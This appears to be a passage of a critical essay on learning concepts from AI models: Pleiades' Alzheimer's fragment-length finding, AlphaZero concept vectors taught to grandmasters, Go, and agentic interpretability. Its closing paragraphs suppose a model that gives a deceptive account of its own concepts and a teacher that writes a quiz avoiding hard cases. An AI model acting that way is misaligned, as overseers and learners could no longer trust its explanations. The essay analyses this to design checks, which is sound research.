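
Biologists already build evolutionary trees by comparing DNA, so this is a rediscovery, though an impressive one for a model that learned from sequences. If the model placed some species on a different branch from the accepted tree, that could lead to a hypothesis. Biologists would then need fossils or other evidence that the model never saw to determine which placement is right.

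In a project with the Mayo Clinic, Goodfire used a DNA model to predict which genetic variants cause disease. The company reports state-of-the-art results on 839,000 variants from ClinVar, a public database, and has released predictions for all 4.2 million variants in it. Correct predictions for variants that experts have already classified show that the predictor works, while predictions for variants of unknown effect are hypotheses. A high score does not show in either case that the model has a concept geneticists lack.

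### How Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease

A study of Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente, did more than match features to known biology. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* introduced the model in 2025. It was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, some of which mark methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups that help control which genes are active. The largest version has 7 billion parameters.

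Part of the training data was cell-free DNA, short pieces of DNA that cells release into the blood, often as they die. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools to form nucleosomes, with about 147 base pairs (the paired letters of DNA) around each spool and about 20 more linking it to the next. Enzymes tend to cut the exposed links, so a typical fragment is about 167 base pairs long.

Prima Mente used blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Researchers kept only DNA fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. The Pleiades model turned each fragment into a vector. A second network combined the vectors for each region, then combined the regions for each person to predict the diagnosis.

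Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes how Goodfire and Prima Mente tried to learn what that prediction depended on. They first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes accurately predicted a fragment's methylation and length, but were less accurate at predicting where in the genome it came from.

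The probes could not show which of these properties affected the diagnosis, so the team trained an SAE on the same layer and then used gradient attribution, which estimates a feature's contribution from how the output responds to very small changes in that feature. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's disease.

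The nine features may represent fewer than nine ideas, since they may cover overlapping ranges of fragment length, as ten dictionary features did for Claude's character count. Length is also a very simple property of the input that even an untrained network might register, and the post reports no comparison with one. The more important result is that the diagnosis depended on length. The post's evidence for this is gradient attribution, which only approximates the effect of removing a feature. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, written for potential customers, reports that the team also ablated the main signals, but only to look for weaker ones.

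The researchers then reduced the fragments' vectors to three dimensions, where fragments of increasing length lay along a smooth U-shaped curve. They measured how sharply the curve bent, and certain points stood out, including ones near 147 and 167 base pairs, the lengths of DNA around a nucleosome without and with its linker. The researchers suggest that the model uses extra capacity to represent these lengths.

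The evidence for this is hard to judge because the post calls the bend near 167 a minimum in one passage and a peak in another. Fragments of about these lengths are also the most common in blood, so a model could represent them differently because its training data contained so many of them, whether or not they matter for disease.

### Eleven measurements and 25 people

The team then tried to replace the large model with something a person could follow. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements for each person.

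The researchers replaced each value with its rank among the regions in the same person to reduce differences between batches of samples. If three regions have median lengths of 160, 170 and 165 base pairs, their ranks are 1, 3 and 2. These ranks stay the same if a laboratory procedure adds five base pairs to every length, but they can change if the procedure affects some regions more than others.

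The team resampled the training data 100 times and kept the eleven measurements that the selection method chose at least 90 times. They then used a logistic regression, the same kind of model as a linear probe for a yes-or-no label, to predict the diagnosis from those measurements. They tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA.

The score is the AUROC, another name for the AUC, on which guessing gives 0.5. The researchers put methylation and estimates of which cell types the DNA came from through the same procedure:

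| Measurements | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The first interval runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect. To see why it is so wide, suppose 12 of the 25 people had the disease. There would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the classifier ranked about 122 of them correctly. Each patient appears in 13 pairs, so moving one patient from the top of the list to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 13/156, or about 0.08.

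The study therefore gives some evidence that fragment length predicts the diagnosis, but little evidence about how well. It also doesn't establish that length predicts it better than methylation does, because the methylation interval reaches 0.79 and the post doesn't report a test of the difference on these 25 people. The apparent gain from combining measurements is even smaller.

Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 146* reports an AUROC of about 0.82 for the full Pleiades system. The classifier that uses eleven measurements scored 0.78, so it may retain most of the large model's performance, which would be a success for the explanation. However, the test is too small to distinguish 0.78 from 0.82, and similar scores don't prove that the two classifiers work the same way.

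The final classifier scored 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. Goodfire suggests that the pattern may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's disease. The result is evidence against a general signal of brain disease, but a classifier that had learned a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would probably fail on Parkinson's samples too.

### From the model to the disease

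Goodfire acknowledges that looking inside Pleiades cannot show why patients' DNA fragments differ, even if the interpretation is correct and the model does rely on fragment length. The disease might kill different cells or change how enzymes cut DNA, or the difference might come from how the blood was collected.

Cell-free DNA is unusually easy to disturb. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, warn that the type of collection tube and the delay before processing can change the distribution of fragment lengths. In one study they review, healthy people had more short fragments and fewer long ones 30 minutes after a meal, and the trend had reversed after two hours. If patients gave blood after breakfast and healthy volunteers gave it before, a classifier could learn to separate the groups by whether they had eaten rather than by whether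 they had the disease.

The OPTIMA test offers some protection against quirks of the Oxford samples, which are less likely to help the model on samples collected elsewhere. It doesn't protect against differences between patients and volunteers that exist in both cohorts.

Liu and colleagues report that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than heavily methylated ones, so a measure of length may partly reflect methylation. Methylation may still be useful for detecting Alzheimer's disease, despite the score of 0.55. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research*, a 2025 review, describes researchers who used methylation to tell which DNA in the blood came from neurons, and who correctly identified everyone with the disease in their sample.

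The Pleiades study looked up the genes near its chosen regions and found some with known or plausible links to the disease. This is weak support, because the study had only searched regions that distinguish relevant cell types. A biological explanation would need experiments showing what changes the fragments. Scientists have studied fragment length in cancer for much longer, but *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* (May 2026) still describes the mechanisms there as incompletely understood.

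### Looking for the pattern in other patients

Researchers had studied fragment length in Alzheimer's disease before Pleiades. Liu and colleagues cite an exploratory study in which patients had about as much cell-free DNA in total as healthy older people, but significantly less at the peaks near 166 and 500 base pairs. But *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 healthy people and found no significant difference in median length (167 and 165 base pairs, p = 0.451). Both results can be right, because the distribution of lengths can change shape while the median stays the same. Pleiades also pointed to particular regions, which an overall median would miss.

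The largest related study since then is Johns Hopkins University's *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* (2026), in which Annapragada, Foda and colleagues examined 1,576 people. They built a classifier for liver disease using data from 423 people and tested it on a separate group of 221, nearly nine times as many as in the OPTIMA test. They also saw changes in people with neurodegenerative conditions, but there were too few of these people to build a classifier for each condition, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Based Liquid Biopsy May Detect Liver Fibrosis, Cirrhosis and Chronic Disease Signals* (2026).

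An archive record, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, states that fragmentation patterns detected Alzheimer's disease in a group of 645 people, but it gives no accuracy. The record seems to describe an earlier version of the Johns Hopkins study, because two of its cohorts are almost the same size as cohorts in that study. The Alzheimer's claim does not appear in the study's published abstract.

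These studies make it more plausible that fragmentation changes in diseases other than cancer, but the link between the 11 measurements from Pleiades and Alzheimer's disease is still a hypothesis. None of the studies tested those measurements, and no larger test of the Pleiades classifier appears to have come out by early December 2026, although Goodfire said in January that validation in larger cohorts was under way. The abstract of *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a 2026 conference paper on Pleiades, gives no accuracy for Alzheimer's disease. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is running a clinical study of Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK, which could provide much better evidence.

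### An old concept with a new use

Both companies have reasons to present the result as more than that. Goodfire sells interpretability services, and on its sales page it calls the work the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. It is more careful in its account for customers, where it writes "if validated". In November 2026 The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks about buying Goodfire or working with it.

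Prima Mente wants to sell diagnostics, and GEN repeats the company's figure of 89% success in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. A new test would join four blood tests for signs of Alzheimer's that the US Food and Drug Administration has already cleared, according to National Geographic's *What Alzheimer’s Blood Tests Can’t Tell You About Your Dementia Risk* (2026). Academic studies can involve commercial interests too. Several of the Johns Hopkins researchers founded companies that work on cell-free DNA. The results could still be right, but these interests are a good reason to wait for people with no stake in the answer to check them.

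Fragment length was well established long before Pleiades. Liu and colleagues trace its use in detecting cancer to a 2012 patent, and researchers have also used it in prenatal testing. Goodfire claims only that nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's disease. The contribution was to pick one familiar measurement out of many and suggest that it deserved more attention. That can save a laboratory a lot of time if the suggestion is better than what an expert would have tried anyway, but the exploratory study suggests that at least some experts were already trying fragment length.

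Fragment length is therefore not a machine-only concept. Its link to Alzheimer's disease could still count as machine-only knowledge in Schut and colleagues' sense, but it isn't clear that Pleiades had learned it. Pleiades was originally trained on DNA without diagnoses. The second network learned the link from people whom doctors had already diagnosed, much as the regression in HypotheSAEs learned from click data.

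Biologists were already familiar with fragment lengths and knew how to measure them, so they needed only a one-sentence explanation to know what to look for. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess concepts had no such explanation and had to work from examples.

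## Experiments that taught machine concepts to people

AlphaZero cannot explain a move in words. It returns only the move, an estimate of the result and the continuations it examined. Schut and colleagues therefore taught people its concepts by showing them chess positions, without describing the concepts. Their study follows the concepts from AlphaZero's activations to people's decisions.

### Turning preferred moves into a vector

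The 2022 probing study covered only AlphaZero's network. Schut and colleagues also used its search, which tries out many continuations and chooses one. If a concept is the reason for the choice, it should be more active along the chosen line of play than along a rejected one. This contrast replaces the labels a probe needs, so researchers can look for a concept without first knowing what it is.

For each position, the team looked for the vector $v$ with the smallest L1 norm (the sum of its entries, ignoring their signs) that satisfies

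$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation $t$ moves into the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activation $t$ moves into the rejected one. The team compared the lines to a depth of 5 or 10 moves, counting each player's moves separately. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The team also added inequalities for rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line later. Minimising the norm pushes most entries of $v$ to zero.

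Suppose activations have only three numbers, and the two lines look like this:

| Moves ahead | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |

The vector (1, 0, 0) satisfies both inequalities, since its dot products with the differences are 1 and 2. The vector (0, 1, 0) fails on the second move. The zero vector also satisfies the inequalities as written and has the smallest possible norm, so the search needs an extra condition to exclude it. If each dot product must be at least 1, (1, 0, 0) is the best answer.

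This is a convex optimisation problem, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is only better than its neighbours, and the result doesn't depend on a random starting point as an SAE's dictionary does. But finding a vector proves very little, because some vector will almost always fit, even if AlphaZero had no general reason for its choice. An activation in the layer the team used most has 16,384 numbers, while one position supplies at most a few dozen inequalities.

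The team first checked the method on known concepts, using labelled examples. In that layer, the inequalities held on new examples 99% of the time for the presence of a piece, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for concepts from Stockfish. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along the vectors for strategic themes made it better at solving puzzles on those themes. This is evidence that AlphaZero uses such vectors, but it comes from themes that people had already named.

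### Filtering the candidates

To look for new concepts, the team had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself. As Schut (2025) explains in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, they then compared two late versions of AlphaZero, both stronger than any human player. Ideas that separate these versions are ones AlphaZero learned late. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale of playing strength, so by the standard formula it should score about 61% of the points in a match. The team kept 3,974 positions where the two versions preferred different moves and the difference mattered to the stronger version's evaluation.

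Many of the resulting vectors still described familiar ideas or applied to a single position. The team first filtered them for *teachability*, which they tested on another network. For each vector, they collected prototypes, other positions where the same inequalities hold between AlphaZero's chosen and rejected lines. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version's first choice on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The team trained it to match the finished version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest.

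Training on any positions from a stronger player might help, so the team trained control students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved much less on the prototypes than students trained on prototypes did. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student could reach a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. However, students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the control students did, so part of their advantage was general chess skill rather than knowledge of the particular concept.

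This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter was *novelty*. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and extracted the main directions of variation from each set. They then measured how well each set of directions could rebuild the concept vector:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2$$

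The directions $u_i^{h}$ come from human games and the directions $u_i^{a}$ from AlphaZero's. The weights $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the ones that give the best fit. If the error is 0.5 with the human directions and 0.3 with AlphaZero's, the novelty score is 0.2. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

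The novelty filter compares human play with AlphaZero's play, but how people play only approximates what they know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but avoid it because it is risky against a human opponent. The score is also relative, so a concept that the human directions rebuild well can still pass if AlphaZero's directions rebuild it slightly better.

The team's broader evidence for machine-only knowledge has the same limitation. In the layer they used most, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games spanned 7,857, although the positions were about equally varied. AlphaZero's games therefore contain something that the human games lack. But the extra 412 dimensions can't be counted as 412 new concepts, because activations can also vary in ways that aren't useful to anyone.

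### Four grandmasters and a few dozen puzzles

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player studied three or four concepts, mostly different from those the others studied, and worked at home in three phases:

1. **Baseline.** The player had two hours to solve about four puzzles per concept, giving a move and writing down their thoughts.
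2. **Learning.** The player had one hour to study AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, along with some of the alternatives it had considered.
3. **Test.** The player had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts.

Each player saw roughly 24 to 32 different positions, or 36 to 48 puzzles counting those repeated in the second phase. The team divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reason for it.

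| Player | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published change for the fourth player is +6, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16 in the last phase. By the table's counts, the players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

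The players called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and found some of the moves unnatural. In one puzzle, a player wanted to sacrifice a bishop for an attack that would have led to a draw. AlphaZero made a quiet pawn move and kept its advantage. After seeing this, the player called their own choice "too emotional".

### Teaching without a name

In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack with the capture Rxh5. AlphaZero instead moved the queen back to c1. The plan was to bring the queen to c4 and regroup the other pieces on the same side of the board, away from the attack. According to AlphaZero's analysis, only this slow plan kept an advantage. The grandmaster given this puzzle chose Rxh5, judging that it was White's only way to reach equality.

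Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as dynamic manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that such labels oversimplify the concepts. A player who learned only this description would not know when to leave a promising attack and when to continue it. The examples at least include the circumstances in which AlphaZero left the attack. Chess players often learn from examples too, by solving sets of puzzles on a theme.

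Examples can leave the concept unclear too. In another pair of puzzles, the plans look quite different although they share a concept vector. In one, White moves a bishop to g5 to provoke a black pawn to h6, then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster had moved it straight to e3, a natural developing move. But the pawn's advance slightly exposes the black king, and in one continuation White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would leave White losing if the pawn were not on h6. In the other puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later pushes a pawn from in front of its own king.

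The player who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four afterwards. Schut and colleagues say it is not immediately clear what the examples have in common. They tried to find out by linking the concept to known ones in a graph, where it had strong links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These clues are not very specific, because the graph contained 29% of all possible links, according to the 2023 version.

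The 2023 version also describes one player who apparently failed to learn the concept of using extra space to make up for lost material. Before the lesson, the player found AlphaZero's pawn move in one puzzle but missed part of the plan behind it. After the lesson, the player considered AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle but rejected it because it seemed to let Black keep the extra material.

### Did the players learn the concepts?

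Schut and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept, since four players are too few for firm conclusions. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the published standard error suggests. The average improvement was 0.85 puzzles per concept, about seven times the published standard error of 0.12. But the 13 changes are whole numbers that add up to 11. Even if they were as similar as possible (five rises of 2, three rises of 1, three zeros and two falls of 1), the usual standard error would be 0.32, so the average is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. A sign test on the eight rises and two falls gives a p-value of 0.11.

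More seriously, the published design has no comparison group. Every player took the baseline test first, then saw the solutions. After a dozen examples in which AlphaZero ignored an obvious attack or capture, a sensible player would start looking for quiet, surprising moves, even without learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players already search for unusual ideas and are harder to influence. That may be true, but a comparison group could have tested it. The student networks did have a comparison group, which trained on random positions.

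*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess website Lichess, questions whether the players lacked the concepts. Strong players often notice an idea but reject it because they miss an important move several steps later. In the bishop puzzle, the position of one pawn decides whether a queen sacrifice wins or loses. A grandmaster could understand the value of provoking that pawn and still not calculate far enough to see that it matters here. In the baseline test, players had about ten minutes per puzzle, or less for the player who had 16 puzzles.

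The notes from the last phase partly support this objection. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, so finding the idea was not always the hard part. But an hour of studying examples is unlikely to make a grandmaster much better at calculating. If the improvement is real, the players probably learned something about which moves deserved attention, either the specific concepts or a general preference for AlphaZero's style.

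The scoring also treats AlphaZero's moves as the right answers, though sometimes they are not right for a human player. In one drawn position, AlphaZero forced the draw immediately. The grandmaster pointed out that other moves would have kept some winning chances at no risk, since a human opponent might make a mistake. AlphaZero chooses moves assuming strong replies, so that possibility did not affect its choice. In another drawn position, several moves were equally good, and the team lists this puzzle as a failure of its selection method.

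The experiment provides some evidence that players agree with AlphaZero more often after studying its choices. To find out whether they learned a particular concept, researchers could teach each player one concept, then test them on it and on another they had not studied. Larger gains on the studied concept would be hard to explain as a general change in style. Researchers could also give players the calculations for several candidate moves without revealing AlphaZero's choice. If the players then found the right move without a lesson, they had lacked the calculation rather than the concept.

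### Learning from Go programs

Go players learned from machines without anyone looking inside a network. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, professionals began training with programs that suggest moves and evaluate positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that link exposure to AI with better and more original moves, but also with players settling on fewer patterns. Opening strategies changed quickly after AlphaGo, then stabilised.

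The new study, from October 2026, measures how much the fate of one part of the board depends on others. It represents a position as a network of connected groups of stones and contested areas. The method places a stone at a random empty point and uses KataGo, an open-source Go program, to see how the predicted ownership of each part changes. Parts whose predicted ownership tends to change together get a stronger link, and the links are adjusted for distance, size and vulnerability.

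They define a position's *tension* as the largest eigenvalue of its table of link strengths. Two parts joined by a link of strength 1 have a tension of 1, and three parts all linked to each other at strength 1 have a tension of 2. High tension means a player cannot easily settle one area without affecting the rest of the board.

In professional games, tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then stayed above its old level. Tension in modern professional games is close to that in games by Leela Zero, a strong program. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise to learning from AI, and they have a good argument that general improvement did not cause it. Weaker players have tenser games, because beginners get into many messy local fights. If professionals had simply improved in the old way, their games should have become less tense.

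Still, the rise began eight years before AlphaGo. The study links the early rise to programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were far weaker than professionals, so professionals may not have copied them. Changes in which styles of play were popular, or in who played in the tournaments, might also have contributed. The study is observational, and there is no group of modern professionals who never saw a strong program.

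The professionals also did not simply copy where programs place their stones. In tournaments between programs of mixed strength, moves tended to be farther from the previous move, nearer the edge and less often in contact with enemy stones. Human play after 2016 shifted slightly the other way on all three measures. People still made more mistakes as fights accumulated in the middle of the game, while the programs' error rates seemed to stay low. If AI caused the rise in tension, professionals adopted a more demanding style without gaining the programs' ability to handle it.

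### A strategy that outlasted its machines

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the comparison group that the chess study lacked. The researchers asked 1,155 people to collect points by making ten moves through a network. Following a link changed a person's score by between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach the links worth 400 points. People tend to avoid early losses, so the researchers expected few participants to find it.

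The participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned the game by trial and error on 1,000 networks. All other players were human. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether that player was a human or a machine. They watched the player's moves, copied them and then tried the same networks themselves. All later networks were different, so memorising a path did not help.

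In the populations without machines, only 1 of 600 people discovered the strategy, and 4 others learned it from that person's line of successors. People learned it in all 15 populations that started with machines, and in 9 of these they kept it to the last generation. By then, the machines had been gone for four generations. In each generation after the first, about 30% to 50% of the people in these populations also described the strategy in writing, although nobody passed these descriptions on.

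Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's strategy can last among people if it is hard for them to discover, easy to learn and visibly better. Their game was well suited to all three conditions. Players could see who had the highest score, and 87% chose to learn from that player. The benefit of AlphaZero's queen move is much harder to see, because it comes many moves later and depends on accurate play. Chess players may therefore abandon such an idea even after learning it.

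The strategy also relied on an idea people already had. Anyone who has saved money understands giving something up now for a larger reward later. People learned from the machines that this idea worked in an unfamiliar game, much as Pleiades pointed researchers to fragment length. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn a machine's discovery by watching its behaviour and pass it on, but it doesn't show that they can do this with an idea that is new to them.

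### What looking inside added

Chess players had also learned from AlphaZero by studying its games, before anyone searched its activations for new concepts. They noticed habits such as advancing the pawns at the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues object that people who study games this way look for patterns they already know how to recognise. A concept vector can group positions that look unrelated to a person, such as the bishop retreat and the pawn push in front of the king.

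This is a plausible advantage, but the grandmaster test did not measure it, because all the players studied puzzles that the team had selected using concept vectors. The selection also required an older and a newer version of AlphaZero to disagree about the best move, which researchers can check without examining any activations. Such disagreements alone might be enough to find good lessons.

The closest evidence comes from the student networks, which learned more from prototypes than from random positions. Their general improvement suggests that the concept vectors helped pick instructive positions, which would be useful in itself. But random positions are a weak baseline. A better experiment would give some players puzzles grouped by concept vector and others the same number of puzzles chosen only because two versions of AlphaZero disagreed on them. If both groups improved equally, looking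 inside AlphaZero would have added little to the teaching.

### When the model is also the teacher

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's lines but could not ask about moves outside them. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why their alternatives fail. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) go further in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, proposing that a language model teach its own concepts in conversation.

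In agentic interpretability, a model actively helps a person understand it over several turns of conversation. The model keeps track of what the person knows and finds confusing, and uses this to improve their understanding of it. In one hypothetical example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with quiet positions. It then introduces a new concept under an invented name, similar to neologism learning, and writes puzzles at the player's level.

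A pleasant conversation could leave the learner with a false sense of understanding, so Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether the learner can predict the concept on new cases. The simplest score is the share of predictions that match the concept's true value according to the machine. If a concept is present in 10 of 100 positions, a learner who always answers "absent" gets 90%, so balanced accuracy would be better for rare concepts. When researchers cannot calculate the true value, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring success at a task, for example by checking whether a chess player's rating improves.

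This kind of test could have helped with the dispute over calculation. To find a move, the grandmasters had to recognise an idea and then calculate whether it worked. A player who could tell which new positions called for a concept but still chose the wrong moves would have learned the concept but failed at the calculation.

Conversations are harder to compare than fixed sets of puzzles because each learner's questions change the lesson. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models instead of people for some of the testing, which would be faster and cheaper. But models can respond to lessons that mean nothing to people, as they did when the word "lack" shortened their answers, so a lesson that works on another model would still need to be tested on people.

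The greater risk is that the teacher gives a false account of the concept. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one, so they recommend direct inspection when the stakes are high. A model can also give a false account without being deceptive, since models often can't explain their own behaviour accurately. A language model explaining AlphaZero's moves might rely on chess books instead of AlphaZero's activations, as verbalizers sometimes rely on their own knowledge.

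A teacher that adapts to its student has another reason to simplify. Suppose a simple rule agrees with the real concept in 90 of 100 positions. A student who learns only the rule can score 90% without learning how the concept differs from it. If the teacher also writes the quiz, it may leave out the other ten positions, and the student will get a perfect score. Someone other than the teacher should therefore choose the test positions, using the concept's measured value in the network, and include many where the simple rule fails.

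Researchers could also check the teacher's account by changing the model during the conversation. Kim and colleagues call this "open-model surgery" and compare it with operations in which surgeons talk to an awake patient. If the model's explanation for a queen move cites a certain concept, researchers can suppress that concept and see whether the move changes. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with the effects of each change. Kim and colleagues propose this for future research and do not test it.
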